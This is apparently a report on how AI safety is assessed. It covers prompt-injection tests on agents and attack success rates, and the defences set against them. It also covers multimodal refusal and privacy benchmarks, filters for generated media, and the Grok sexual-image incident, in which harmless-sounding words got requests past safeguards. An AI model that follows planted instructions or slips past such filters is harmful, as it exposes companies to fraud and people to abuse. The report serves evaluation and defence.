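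| Browser use, Opus 5 | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | Unclear | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios | None |
| Gray Swan benchmark, Fable 5.1 | Up to 15 | No, the attacks came from earlier competitions | 1.0% chance of a success within 15 attempts | Not tested |

The entry "unclear" matters because the browser test produced the most striking result. Anthropic calls that test adaptive, but describes selected environments that already contain attacks by professional red-teamers. Anthropic doesn't say whether the red-teamers revised those attacks after trying them against the safeguards, and CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% shows how much such revisions can matter.

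Results are easiest to compare within one row of a test. In the computer-use test, the same attacker succeeded in 7.14% of attempts on the older Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.54% on Opus 5, a real improvement against attacks of this type. The successful attempts on Opus 4.8 broke 7 of the 14 scenarios at least once. This per-scenario figure matters when an attacker can try many times, for example by sending a hundred invoices.

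Older results from what appears to be the same test were far worse. VentureBeat reported that when Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, used a graphical interface, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt. Within 200 attempts, they succeeded 78.6% of the time (11 of 14 scenarios), or 57.1% (8 of 14) with safeguards on. If the test was the same, protection for computer use went from poor to fairly good in under six months.

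Different rows shouldn't be compared, because 0.19% is the share of experts' attempts that succeeded, while 1.0% is the chance that an attack succeeds within 15 fixed attempts. A benchmark can also change while keeping the same name. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 had a 2.0% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts in the July card and 4.8% in the September card, but the benchmark had grown in between from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The later runs also used general safety filters that sometimes passed a request to an older model. This happened in 23% of Fable 5.1's runs, so its 1.0% partly reflects how well Claude Opus 4.8 resisted the attacks.

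Models from different developers can be compared, with care. In the July card, the chance that an attack would succeed within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, compared with 16.5% for Muse Spark, the model in Meta's consumer agent, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Differences in set-up don't explain Anthropic's lead, because its models ran without their injection safeguards, while the others ran as offered to the public, possibly with safeguards. However, models that were targets in the competitions behind the benchmark do worse on it, because people tailored attacks to them, and Anthropic dropped such models from its September comparison. Rankings can also change quickly, and by the September card Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had replaced Muse Spark as the strongest model from outside Anthropic, at 9.2% on the enlarged benchmark.

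Fable 5.1 is still most vulnerable to planted instructions when it works from screenshots. Its chance of following them within 15 attempts was 4.1% when it operated a computer through a graphical interface, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it called tools. The 4.1% figure is the relevant one for a company whose assistant works through the bank's website instead of a direct software connection.

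The live contest gives the strongest evidence of the four, because people attacked the actual model and could learn from its replies. Anthropic reported attack success rates from 0.19%, for Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, to 14.29% for the weakest model. But without safeguards, Opus 4.8 failed in 81 of the 129 browser scenarios, so a good result in a live contest doesn't carry over to every use of a model.

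### Better models or narrower permissions?

*Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, an article in The Decoder, contrasts the model's browser result with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The practical disagreement is over whether training can make successful attacks rare enough for companies to give agents broad access and accept the remaining risk, as they accept that an employee will sometimes fall for a fraudulent email. If it can't, companies have to restrict what an agent can do, however well it scores.

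The argument for relying on better models is that they are improving quickly. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 31.5% of browser attempts on Opus 4.8 and 3.70% on Opus 5. But reaching zero took safeguards as well as the model. These safeguards, which Anthropic calls auto mode, check incoming material for planted instructions and block outgoing tool calls that look dangerous. Claude Mythos 5 failed in 71 of the 129 scenarios without auto mode and in none with it.

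Auto mode still relies on classifiers, which can misjudge a case as a model can. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attackers easily bypassed defences that had reported attack success rates of 0%. They also found one attack template that worked, with small changes, in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. Even if attacks rarely succeed, an agent that reads thousands of outside documents a day gives attackers many chances. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training needs support from designs that restrict what agents can do and keep untrusted material away from decisions about which action to take.

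Debenedetti and colleagues tested a simple way to narrow an agent's permissions, in which the agent chose the tools it needed before reading anything from outside and could then use no others. The success rate of attacks on GPT-4o fell to 7.5%. An agent that has only a tool for reading email can't send any, whatever instructions a message contains. The method fails if the agent can't know in advance which tools it will need, or if the task and the attack need the same tools, as they did in 17% of cases. Paying invoices is an example of the second problem, because the bookkeeper and the fraudster both want the assistant to make a payment.

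A stricter design splits the agent in two. One part plans and makes tool calls but never sees outside text, while an isolated part reads the invoice and returns only specific values, such as the amount. A planted instruction then can't add a new action, but it can still corrupt a value, so the agent might pay €7,840 on a bill for €1,840. Goel observes that reducing an agent's authority is hard without breaking functions people want, and that approval steps add delay.

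Companies can use both approaches. A US government request for information in the Federal Register (2026) lists giving agents the least privilege they need and training models to rank instructions by their source among the measures that organisations already use. The evidence favours fixed limits on what an agent can do wherever the harm would be severe or irreversible, because a measured attack success rate covers only the attacks that were tried, while a limit also holds against new wording. If the invoice assistant can send email only to addresses already on file, it can't send the customer list to a stranger, whatever the invoice says. The model's own resistance matters most for harm that its permissions allow, such as overpaying a supplier the company already knows.

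Another reason for fixed limits is that a planted instruction can lie dormant in the assistant's memory for weeks. In a survey that ran to April 2026, Chu found no benchmark that tests attacks lasting from one session to another, although one research team had planted false memories in 98.2% of its attempts. The company therefore has no success rate to rely on for such attacks, but it can still stop the assistant from writing payment details to its memory.

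## How are the risks of understanding images, audio and video assessed?

The invoice assistant can also do harm with pictures and recordings that no outsider has tampered with. An employee could photograph a handwritten request for a forged invoice, hoping that the assistant refuses such requests only when they are typed. A supplier's photo of damaged goods might reveal where the supplier lives. The assistant might repeatedly mishear amounts spoken by a supplier with an unfamiliar accent.

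### Do refusals carry over from text?

Developers build many multimodal models by training a language model on text, including examples of harmful requests to refuse, and then connecting an encoder for pictures or sound. If the later training contains few harmful pictures, the model may learn to describe pictures without learning when to refuse. In *MM-SafetyBench* (2023), an early test of this, the open model LLaVA-1.5 refused harmful questions or added a warning when they came with an unrelated picture, but it gave harmful answers far more often when the picture matched the question.

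Leading models now refuse plainly harmful requests about as often in other forms as in text. *MUSE* (2026) put 200 such requests to each model and counted refusals:

| Model | Text | Image | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 96% | Not accepted | Not accepted |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92% | 96% | 95% | 92% to 93% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 71% | Not accepted | Not accepted |

GPT-4o's drop is partly due to how replies were counted. None of its valid replies to the image requests complied fully, but replies that didn't address the request weren't counted as refusals.

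Models do worse when the harmful content is in the picture and the text is ordinary. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten models on combinations of three kinds of question and eight image conditions, and found that refusals depended mainly on the text. When a harmful picture came with a harmless question, nine of the ten models refused less than 26% of the time. Some of those answers were probably fine, since a harmless question about a disturbing picture can deserve a reply.

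Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *VoxSafeBench* that models refuse harmful requests about as often in speech as in text, but often protect secrets less well in speech. Gemini 3 Pro disclosed credentials such as account numbers in 23.9% of typed tests and about 80% of spoken ones. A company whose assistant takes voice messages would miss this weakness if it tested only typed requests.

### Two harmless inputs, one dangerous pair

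*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) introduced SIUO, a benchmark in which each picture and question are harmless separately but dangerous together. One case concerns flying a kite near power lines. A parent might, for example, send a photo of a field with power lines along one edge and ask how to get a kite as high as possible there. Without the photo, tips about wind and string would be a suitable answer.

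To answer safely, the model has to detect the power lines and take into account that a high kite could drift into them and that its string can conduct electricity. A good answer advises the family to move well away from the lines, then gives the tips. Many tests would count a flat refusal as safe, but it would leave the parent unaware of the danger, so SIUO scores safety and usefulness separately.

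Researchers wrote 167 of the cases by hand, in nine areas that include self-harm, privacy and crime, and people judged the answers of 15 models. The safest, GPT-4V, gave safe answers about 53% of the time, and 13 of the 15 scored below 50%. Those models are long out of date. Pairs of pictures and questions like these are also hard to mass-produce. When the researchers used GPT-4o to write questions for 2,000 pictures, only 102 pairs passed the checks, and these were easier for models than the handwritten ones.

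*MCBench* (Luong, Vu and colleagues, 2026) adds sound, with 1,196 scenarios that each combine a picture, a sound and some words. The safe and unsafe versions of a scenario differ in only one or two conditions. The best models, which included Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged about 64% of scenarios correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy improved when a written description replaced the picture, so the models were often missing something in the picture, not just misjudging the danger.

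### How a matched test works

A matched test puts the same request to a model in several forms and compares how often its answers are unsafe in each form. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) turned 972 harmful requests into 24 forms each, including words printed in a picture, synthetic speech, generated video and combinations. The conversion has to preserve the meaning, or the test partly measures how well the pictures convey the request. To check this, two models compared each generated picture and video with the original request, and in the first round they accepted 80.6% of the pictures and 73.5% of the videos. The team regenerated the rest, and people decided the cases still in dispute.

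The test also needs harmless requests, to catch models that simply refuse everything, and a control for the mere presence of a picture. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) sent typed requests alone, with a plain white picture, with an unrelated photo and with filler text, and found that even the white picture could change how often models refused. Here are invented results for one model:

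| Form of the request | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Typed | 5% | 10% |
| Typed, with a blank picture | 9% | 6% |
| Partly shown in a picture | 20% | 5% |

Results for typed requests and pictures differ by 15 percentage points. Four of those points appear even when the picture is blank, so the picture's content accounts for at most 11.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Contextual Safety in Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, rebuilt MM-SafetyBench with a harmless twin for every harmful request. A request for tips on evading taxes, for instance, has a twin that asks how to reduce them legally. The score is the harmonic mean of two rates:

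score = 2 × R × A / (R + A)

where *R* is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and *A* is the share of harmless ones that it answers. The harmonic mean stays low if either rate is low. After one kind of safety training, LLaVA-1.5 refused every harmful request about illegal activity but answered only 3.1% of the harmless twins, which gives a score of 6. A benchmark without the twins would have ranked it first.

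On the same topic, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 62.9% of harmful requests and answered 96.9% of harmless ones. GPT-5-Mini refused 85.6% of the harmful requests and answered all the harmless ones, but it was also the judge and may have favoured its own replies. Replacing the benchmark's original pictures with better ones raised the attack success rate (here, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer) from 22.7% to 41.0%. Low attack success rates on the old benchmark are therefore weak evidence of safety.

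### Benchmarks for video and sound

For *Video-SafetyBench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) made 1,132 ten-second videos and wrote two questions for each. One question states the harmful aim openly, and the other replaces the harmful words with a neutral phrase such as "the device shown in the video". Across 24 models, the average attack success rate was 39.1% with the openly harmful questions and 67.2% with the neutral wording. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with rates of 7.8% and 19.9% respectively.

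Attacks can succeed more often when a model receives more frames of a video. Attacks with neutral wording succeeded against Qwen2.5-VL-72B 66.9% of the time when it received one frame of each video and 77.2% of the time when it received 64. A test that samples only a few frames could therefore understate the risk of a product that samples many.

The averages also depend on the mix of topics. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 14.8% of the openly harmful questions overall, but to 77.1% of those about specialised advice, a category that Liu and colleagues describe as generally low-risk. That category makes up less than a tenth of the questions but over two-fifths of GPT-4o's unsafe answers. The judge model agreed with people 91% of the time but wrongly flagged 12.3% of safe answers as unsafe, so when a model's rate is low, like Claude's 7.8%, many of the answers counted as unsafe may be false alarms.

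*AudioTrust* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested how 14 models handle audio, using more than 4,420 recordings. Its 26 tasks cover fairness, hallucination, safety, privacy, robustness to noise, and authentication, which includes resistance to cloned voices. In the safety tasks, synthetic voices make harmful requests in an angry or sad tone, because an emotional voice might make a model more likely to comply. The commercial models refused nearly all requests for help with illegal activities, while refusal rates varied widely among the open models.

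Those requests would be harmful in writing too. VoxSafeBench also has tasks in which only the sound signals a risk, such as a child asking how to drill holes in a wall. Gemini 3 Pro took the child's voice into account in 39.5% of these cases, and GPT-4o's audio model did so in none. A model can fail because it doesn't recognise the voice, recognises it but doesn't act on it, or lacks the knowledge to respond appropriately. Wang and colleagues separated these causes with two further tests. When asked directly whether the speaker was a child or an adult, Gemini 3 Pro was right 83.1% of the time. When they added a written note that the speaker was a child, the model responded appropriately in 85.0% of cases. So it could usually recognise a child's voice and respond appropriately to a child, but it often answered as if an adult had asked.

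The children's voices were synthetic, which could have affected the results. For four other tasks, the team repeated the test with human recordings, and average scores changed by no more than 3.2 points.

### What photographs and voices give away

Even without a caption, a photo can reveal where it was taken through road markings, plants or building styles. To measure this risk, a tester gives the model photos with known coordinates, calculates the distance between each guess and the true location, and reports the share of guesses within a chosen radius. *VeilLens* (2026) uses radii of 0.5, 1, 5, 10 and 100 km, and counts a guess within 10 km as a privacy failure. A guess that close may be enough to endanger someone hiding from a violent ex-partner, but a burglar would need a much more precise one.

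*Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 25 models could work out where photos were taken, using four sets of photos. The models did poorly on generic street views but reached 61% accuracy on images like those posted on social media. Revealing captions add to the risk. In a test with Korean street views, *AI Knows Where You Are* (Wang, Shao and Kim, 2025) found that they made guesses much more accurate.

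Benchmarks have also made general models look less capable than they are. In *Where or Who?*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that 56% to 98% of the test photos in common benchmarks came from photographers whose other pictures were in the reference data. A specialised system can therefore score well by recognising the photographer's habits instead of the place. When the team removed this overlap, two general vision-language models rose to first and second place. This makes the risk more widespread, because people need no special skill to use a general model.

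To test whether a model can identify people from their faces, the tester shows it photos of people whose names are known and counts correct names, wrong names and refusals. The tester also shows it a copy of each photo with the face hidden, to see how much it relied on other clues, such as a name badge or a team shirt. Refusals and ability need separate scores here too. *MultiPriv* (2025) tests re-identification, a broader task that can also draw on such clues. In its tests, GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused often, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had intermediate refusal rates.

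Voices can reveal personal traits. *HearSay Benchmark* (2026) tests whether a model can infer eight of them, including age, income, weight and health, from recordings of speakers whose real traits are known. It measures how often the model refuses to guess and how often its guesses are right, and it controls for blind guessing. Without that control, a model that always answered "man" would score 70% on a test in which 70% of the speakers were men. When VoxSafeBench reused some of this material, Gemini 3 Flash guessed income correctly 51.7% of the time, against 33.3% by chance.

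In the AudioTrust tests, models refused to infer traits such as age and ethnicity only about 9% of the time, and an instruction to protect privacy raised this to just 12%. The same kind of instruction had a larger effect on refusals to disclose private details spoken in a recording, which rose from 30% to 64%. Li and colleagues suggest that models may not treat inferred traits as private at all.

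### Unequal accuracy

A system can treat people unequally by misunderstanding some of them more often. For speech, testers compare word error rates between accents:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

where *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of words that the system substituted, deleted and inserted, and *N* is the number of words the person said. The measure ignores how much each error matters. If the assistant hears "don't pay the March invoice" and drops "don't", the error rate is 20%, the same as if it had dropped "the". A company should therefore also compare how often each group's amounts and instructions come out wrong.

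Quality checks on test recordings can hide the differences between accents that a tester is looking for, because they remove the speech that recognisers transcribe worst. VoxSafeBench left out any synthetic recording on which a speech recogniser's error rate exceeded 5%. This removed 9.2% of the clips with African English accents and 6.8% of those with Indian ones, but only 1.4% to 5.3% of the clips in the different varieties of Chinese. The synthetic voices may partly explain these differences.

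A system can also favour some voices even when it understands every speaker. To test for this, Wang and colleagues had two voices read the same account of a job candidate's qualifications and asked models which candidate was more suitable. They also swapped the order of the voices, in case models tended to choose the first speaker. Models nearly always chose one of the two, partly because the question called for a choice. When the team added a neutral option, the average share of fair answers rose from 2.8% to 14.3%.

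To compare a system's accuracy across skin tones, testers can have people sort photos by tone on a fixed scale and then compare error rates between the groups. Lighting and camera quality should be similar across groups, so that they don't explain any difference. An overall score can hide a large gap between groups. For example, suppose four in five photos show lighter-skinned people and the rest show darker-skinned people. If the system is right on 99% of the first set and 89% of the second, its overall accuracy is 97%.

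### When misunderstanding looks like safety

A model that can't make out a spoken request won't give a harmful answer to it. Testers met the same problem with weak agents, which seemed to resist planted instructions because they couldn't carry them out. Suppose two models each receive 100 harmful voice messages:

| Invented model | Messages understood | Unsafe answers | Unsafe share of all messages | Unsafe share of understood messages |
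|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 20% | 50% |
| B | 100 | 30 | 30% | 30% |

A model that often misunderstands harmful audio requests can look safer than one that understands them, but this advantage may disappear when its developer improves its audio comprehension. To correct for this, Pan and colleagues first ask the model to describe what it saw or heard, then count only the requests it understood. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) also reports rates that take comprehension into account.

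With this correction, combinations of inputs remain a weakness. Gemini 3 Pro gave harmful answers to 6.8% of requests that used one form of input, 19.8% that paired text with one other form, and 27.5% that combined text, sound and a picture or video. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on the last group, at 11.3%. Both models predate Gemini 4.

The correction can make the comparison between forms unfair, because a model may understand different requests in each one. If it understands only the simplest requests in video, its video and text results will cover different sets of requests. Testers can avoid this by comparing results only for requests that the model understood in every form.

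Testers can also detect misunderstanding with harmless requests. *SpeechJBB* (2026) separates refusals from deflections, in which the model neither refuses nor does the task. On average, nine models refused about 25% of harmless spoken requests in a single language and deflected 4.6%. When speakers mixed two languages other than English, refusals rose to 27.3% and deflections to 16.7%. A tester who counted deflections as refusals would wrongly attribute much of this misunderstanding to caution.

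### Judges that can't hear

Some of the models that judge answers receive only text. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) gives the example of a spoken-conversation benchmark whose judge reads transcripts. A transcript is enough to show whether a reply explains how to forge an invoice, but not whether a voice assistant sounded mocking, because, as *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026) points out, a judge that works on text can't assess tone directly.

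Giving the judge the recording helps but does not guarantee accurate judgments. In *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (2026), judges had to choose among eight emotions. A classifier with only the transcript was right 12.5% of the time, no better than chance. The best audio judge was right 68% of the time, but the weakest did little better than chance. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) also warns against assuming that a judge with access to the audio reasons reliably about how something was said.

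Judge models can disagree even when they read the same text. In AudioTrust's tests of attacks in a business setting, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a defence rate of 99.8% when GPT-4o was the judge and 82.6% when Qwen3 was. Human evaluators reviewed the scores, but either figure alone would make the result look more certain than it was.

Model judges can agree more closely with people about non-verbal sounds when the transcript describes those sounds. *MTalk-Bench* (2025) found almost no correlation between the two groups' scores on non-verbal sounds when the models judged raw recordings. When the transcript included notes such as "laughs", the correlation often exceeded 0.85. Someone still has to listen to the recordings to write these notes, so a company that tests its assistant on voice messages should have people listen to at least a sample of them.

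## How are the risks of generated images, voices and video assessed?

The table lists five main kinds of harm from generated images, voices and video, and shows whether the victims had used the system. The examples are invented, except the one about the house of worship, which Rauh and colleagues take from earlier research.

| Harm | Example | Main victims | Had they used the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
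| Sexual images of real people | A man uploads a colleague's holiday photo and asks for a nude version | The colleague | Usually not |
| Impersonation and fraud | A fraudster clones a supplier's voice and leaves new bank details | The supplier and the company that pays | Usually not |
| Fabricated events | A video shows a fire at a chemical plant that never burned | Residents who flee, and the plant's owner | Usually not |
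| Stereotyped depiction | Asked for "a house of worship", a generator draws only Christian churches | People of other faiths | Some had |
| Emotional reliance | A lonely man talks to a voice assistant every night and stops calling his friends | The user | Yes |

Rauh and colleagues also cite evidence that people remember images better than text and find misinformation more convincing in audiovisual form. The same lie or insult may therefore do more harm in a video than in text.

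Harm to people who don't use the system is difficult to measure because the system's own records don't show who they are. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. The 46 are about one in six of the Parliament's women, but "associated with" is a broad category. Only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. For 22 members, the search found pages that put their biography or portrait next to a link to an app for making such images. A search by name also misses private people whose pictures circulate in a group chat.

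### From the prompt to the picture on the screen

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives enough detail to follow one assessment from start to finish:

1. Testers prepared prompts designed to produce forbidden images, including violent and sexual ones.
2. The image generator made 3,112 images from them.
3. An automated grader judged each image ten times, and the consensus counted. It found that 685 images (22.0%) broke OpenAI's rules.
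4. OpenAI checked which of the 685 its filters would have stopped. The prompt filter caught 529 and the image filter 598. Together they caught 658.
5. The remaining 27 images, or 0.87% of the total, would have reached the user.

Filtering reduced the share of outputs that broke the rules from 22.0% (the raw rate) to 0.87%. Neither rate describes ordinary use, because the testers chose prompts likely to cause trouble. But if users find a way around the filters, many more outputs could break the rules than the filtered rate suggests.

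Two filters used together can protect less than their separate scores suggest. The image filter missed 12.7% of the forbidden images and the prompt filter missed 22.8%. If their mistakes were unrelated, about 2.9% of the images, or 20, would get past both. Instead, 27 did, which suggests that an image that gets past one filter is more likely than average to get past the other.

The generator also has a "thinking" mode, which reasons and can search the web before drawing, and often turns a forbidden request into a harmless picture. Its raw rate was only 6.7% (464 of 6,944 images), but the filters caught 87.5% of those 464, compared with 96.1% in the standard mode, so 0.84% of all images still got through. An assessor who knew only the new raw rate and assumed the filters would work as well as before would have predicted about 0.26%. The filters seem to have caught a smaller share because the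 thinking mode had already removed the cases that were easy to catch.

All these figures depend on the grader. A harmful image counts as safe if the grader makes the same mistake as the image filter and classifies it as harmless. OpenAI also doesn't report how often the filters block harmless requests.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) reports results by policy area. The table shows some of them for one of the two new models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of blocked and unsafe cases that reached the user.

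| Policy area | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Share that got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 0.6% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 3.8% |
| Political content | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 3.7% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 22% |
| All areas | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 4.7% |

Filters provide almost all of the protection against sexual content, since only about one prompt in ten led to a safe picture. If they failed, this area would probably get worse faster than any other. For wrongdoing, the model itself produces a safe picture most of the time, but the filters miss more than a fifth of the rest.

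These percentages are based on small numbers. The sexual-content results are consistent with a test of 193 prompts with one unsafe image shown. OpenAI reports that no unsafe images were shown for extremism, but those percentages are consistent with a test of only 39 prompts. A true failure rate of several per cent could easily produce no failures in 39 attempts.

The same card gives an after-filter rate of 1.64% for the older Images 2.0, nearly twice the 0.87% in that model's own card. Different prompts or grading could explain the gap even if the model didn't change. The newer product's rate was lower, at 1.09%, but the difference from 1.64% wasn't statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that the newer product is safer.

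#### Filters for video

Testers of a video generator have to check sound and movement as well as single pictures. For OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the company ran thousands of hostile prompts through a "helpful-only" version of its video generator, meaning one that tries to do whatever the user asks. It then tested the filters on the results:

| Type of content | Unsafe videos blocked | Harmless videos let through |
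|---|---|---|
| Sexual content using a real person's likeness | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Sexual content without a likeness | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 97.0% |
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 94.6% |

Unlike the image cards, the Sora 2 card reports how often the filters block harmless videos. They caught nearly all the self-harm videos but blocked more than one in twenty of the harmless ones. OpenAI doesn't report how often Sora 2 produces unsafe videos before filtering, so readers can't calculate how many would reach users. If half of the hostile prompts produced a violent video, about 2.5% of the prompts would result in one that got past the filters. If one in twenty did, the figure would be about 0.25%.

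The results also have no row for impersonation or fraud, although OpenAI names deceptive use of people's likenesses as a risk. Its stated safeguards included refusing to make videos of public figures from text prompts and requiring consent from other real people. But users still made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. and the children's television host Mister Rogers doing outlandish things. OpenAI intervened only after complaints from families' estates and an actors' union, according to NPR's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026). A filter that scores well on nudity and violence can still allow a video that degrades a dead person but contains neither.

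OpenAI has discontinued Sora 2. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives closing dates of 26 April 2026 for the app and website and 24 September for developers' access. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) links the decision to a shortage of computing power, so the closure is weak evidence of how safe the product was.

### Reusing text tests

Rauh and colleagues proposed two shortcuts for kinds of output that lack their own tests. An evaluator can adapt a test written for text, or convert the output into text and test that. Both save time, but Rauh and colleagues recommended them only as first steps.

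To test whether Images 2.5 could give dangerous help with biology or hacking, OpenAI reused questions from its tests of language models. The generator had to draw a picture containing its reasoning and a final answer, and graders marked only the final answer. On this test, neither of the new models reached OpenAI's "High" capability threshold in either field.

This works if the danger lies in knowing the answer, but a picture can also help by making a procedure easy to follow. For Images 2.0, OpenAI had asked a bioweapons expert to examine infographics about dangerous substances, and the expert found a few accurate enough to potentially help a novice. A test that grades only the final answer could miss that kind of help. OpenAI applied the safeguards for a high-capability model to both generations anyway.

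The second shortcut is transcription. A speech recogniser can write out a voice, a captioning model can describe a picture, and software can split a video into stills. This is quick, but it loses information that may matter. Suppose a cloned voice tells the company's bookkeeper, "Please use our new account from Monday." The transcript is an ordinary business message. The harm comes from the voice sounding like a supplier who never said this, and the transcript doesn't record whose voice it was. Rauh and colleagues list this among the method's main weaknesses, along with the loss of tone, which also limits judges that read only transcripts.

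The converter can also add errors. If a captioning model tends to describe anyone on a motorcycle as a man, a test of its captions will find a different gender bias from the one in the pictures. Stills from a video lose the order of events and the soundtrack. For example, Rauh and colleagues describe footage of a routine military exercise combined with invented audio about an invasion, where checking the pictures alone would reveal nothing false.

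OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes two shortcuts used to test an early voice system. The company converted its text prompts into synthetic speech and graded transcripts of the replies instead of the audio. The model avoided unsafe answers in 95% of text tests and 93% of speech tests. The method was useful for checking whether refusals carried over from text to speech, but it couldn't detect an imitated voice.

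In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o unexpectedly imitated the user's own voice, a hazard that OpenAI had to assess by testing the sound itself. OpenAI therefore restricted the product to a few approved voices and added a classifier that compared the output with the approved voice and ended the conversation if they differed. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, and 96% of its alarms in English were correct. The test covered accidental imitation by one product, not the risk of fraudsters using other programs built to clone voices.

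### Can people tell, and does it matter?

Filter tests can't show whether a fake deceives anyone, so researchers also study the people who see or hear it.

*Human Performance in Detecting Deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants. On average, people classified items correctly 55.5% of the time, and the confidence interval (48.9% to 62.1%) included the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy was about 62% for audio and 57% for video. Results vary a lot between studies. In *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023), 529 people listened to real and synthetic speech and spotted the fakes 73% of the time. Hearing examples of fakes beforehand helped only slightly.

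Both studies used fakes from older generators, so people would probably do worse against the best voices of late 2026. The participants also knew that some clips were fake, while a bookkeeper who gets a message from a familiar supplier has no such warning. For fraud, it matters more whether the clone sounds like the right person. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time.

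For a fraudulent call to succeed, the victim must also believe the story and be able to send the money, and a call to the number on file can still expose the fraud, so the 80% figure isn't the share of fraudulent calls that succeed. An experiment that measured every step would have to try to deceive people who hadn't been warned, which is hard to do ethically.

Persuasion is easier to study. For the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states without close Senate races. Audio clips made by the model shifted political opinions 78% as much as clips made by people, and conversations with the model shifted them 65% as much as conversations with people. Little of the effect remained a week later. This was reassuring about one model in 2024, but newer models may be more persuasive, and fraud can succeed even if the victim is convinced only until the payment goes through.

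The best evidence on emotional reliance comes from *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice. Voice seemed at first to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage shrank among people who used it heavily. Heavier users of all versions were lonelier and more dependent. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use rather than resulted from it. The study was also short, since people may use a chatbot for years.

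Labels could reduce deception if viewers saw them. OpenAI attaches origin information and an invisible watermark to images from its 2.5 generator, but its card gives no figure for how often either survives editing or reposting. If a label survived in 60% of shared copies, platforms displayed it on half of those, and half of the viewers noticed it, only 15% of viewers would get the warning. A missing label also doesn't show that a picture is real, since the picture may come from a generator that doesn't add labels. A label does little for a woman shown in a fake nude image, because the picture can humiliate her even if everyone knows it is fake.

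### The Grok images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began using xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexual images of real people, including children. The most detailed official account is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026).

A series of product changes increased the danger. In March 2025, xAI let people ask Grok's public account on X for pictures, and about a month later it let them ask for edits to existing ones. In July, a new image model was better at preserving the face in the original photo. On 23 and 24 December, X added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on the site, including other people's. Within days, users had found that innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss" got requests past the safeguards.

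The companies say they learned of the problem on 28 December. They introduced their first technical restrictions on @Grok on 8 January and extended them to the other versions of Grok on 14 January.

Nobody knows exactly how many sexualised images Grok made. One news estimate was 1.8 million between 29 December and early January. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated about 3 million over much the same period, including more than 23,000 of children. AI Forensics, a non-profit, examined over 20,000 of Grok's images from the last week of December and found that more than half contained people in minimal clothing. By mid-January, the share in its samples was close to 10%. These groups counted different things, and minimal clothing alone doesn't make an image non-consensual or illegal. The Canadian commissioner took no position on the total. xAI told the commissioner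 that it had no reliable way to break down the figures for its standalone app, while X had removed 126 posts after reports from Canadian users. User reports can therefore greatly understate the problem.

#### What a test before release would have had to cover

A set of forbidden text prompts, like the one OpenAI used for Images 2.0, would have caught only part of this. Testers would also have needed to upload photographs of consenting adults and ask for changes to the clothing. They would have needed to try slang and harmless-sounding words, and keep looking for new ones. For children, testers can check whether the system recognises that a photo shows a child and refuses to alter the child's clothes, since they can't simply try to produce the illegal images and count them.

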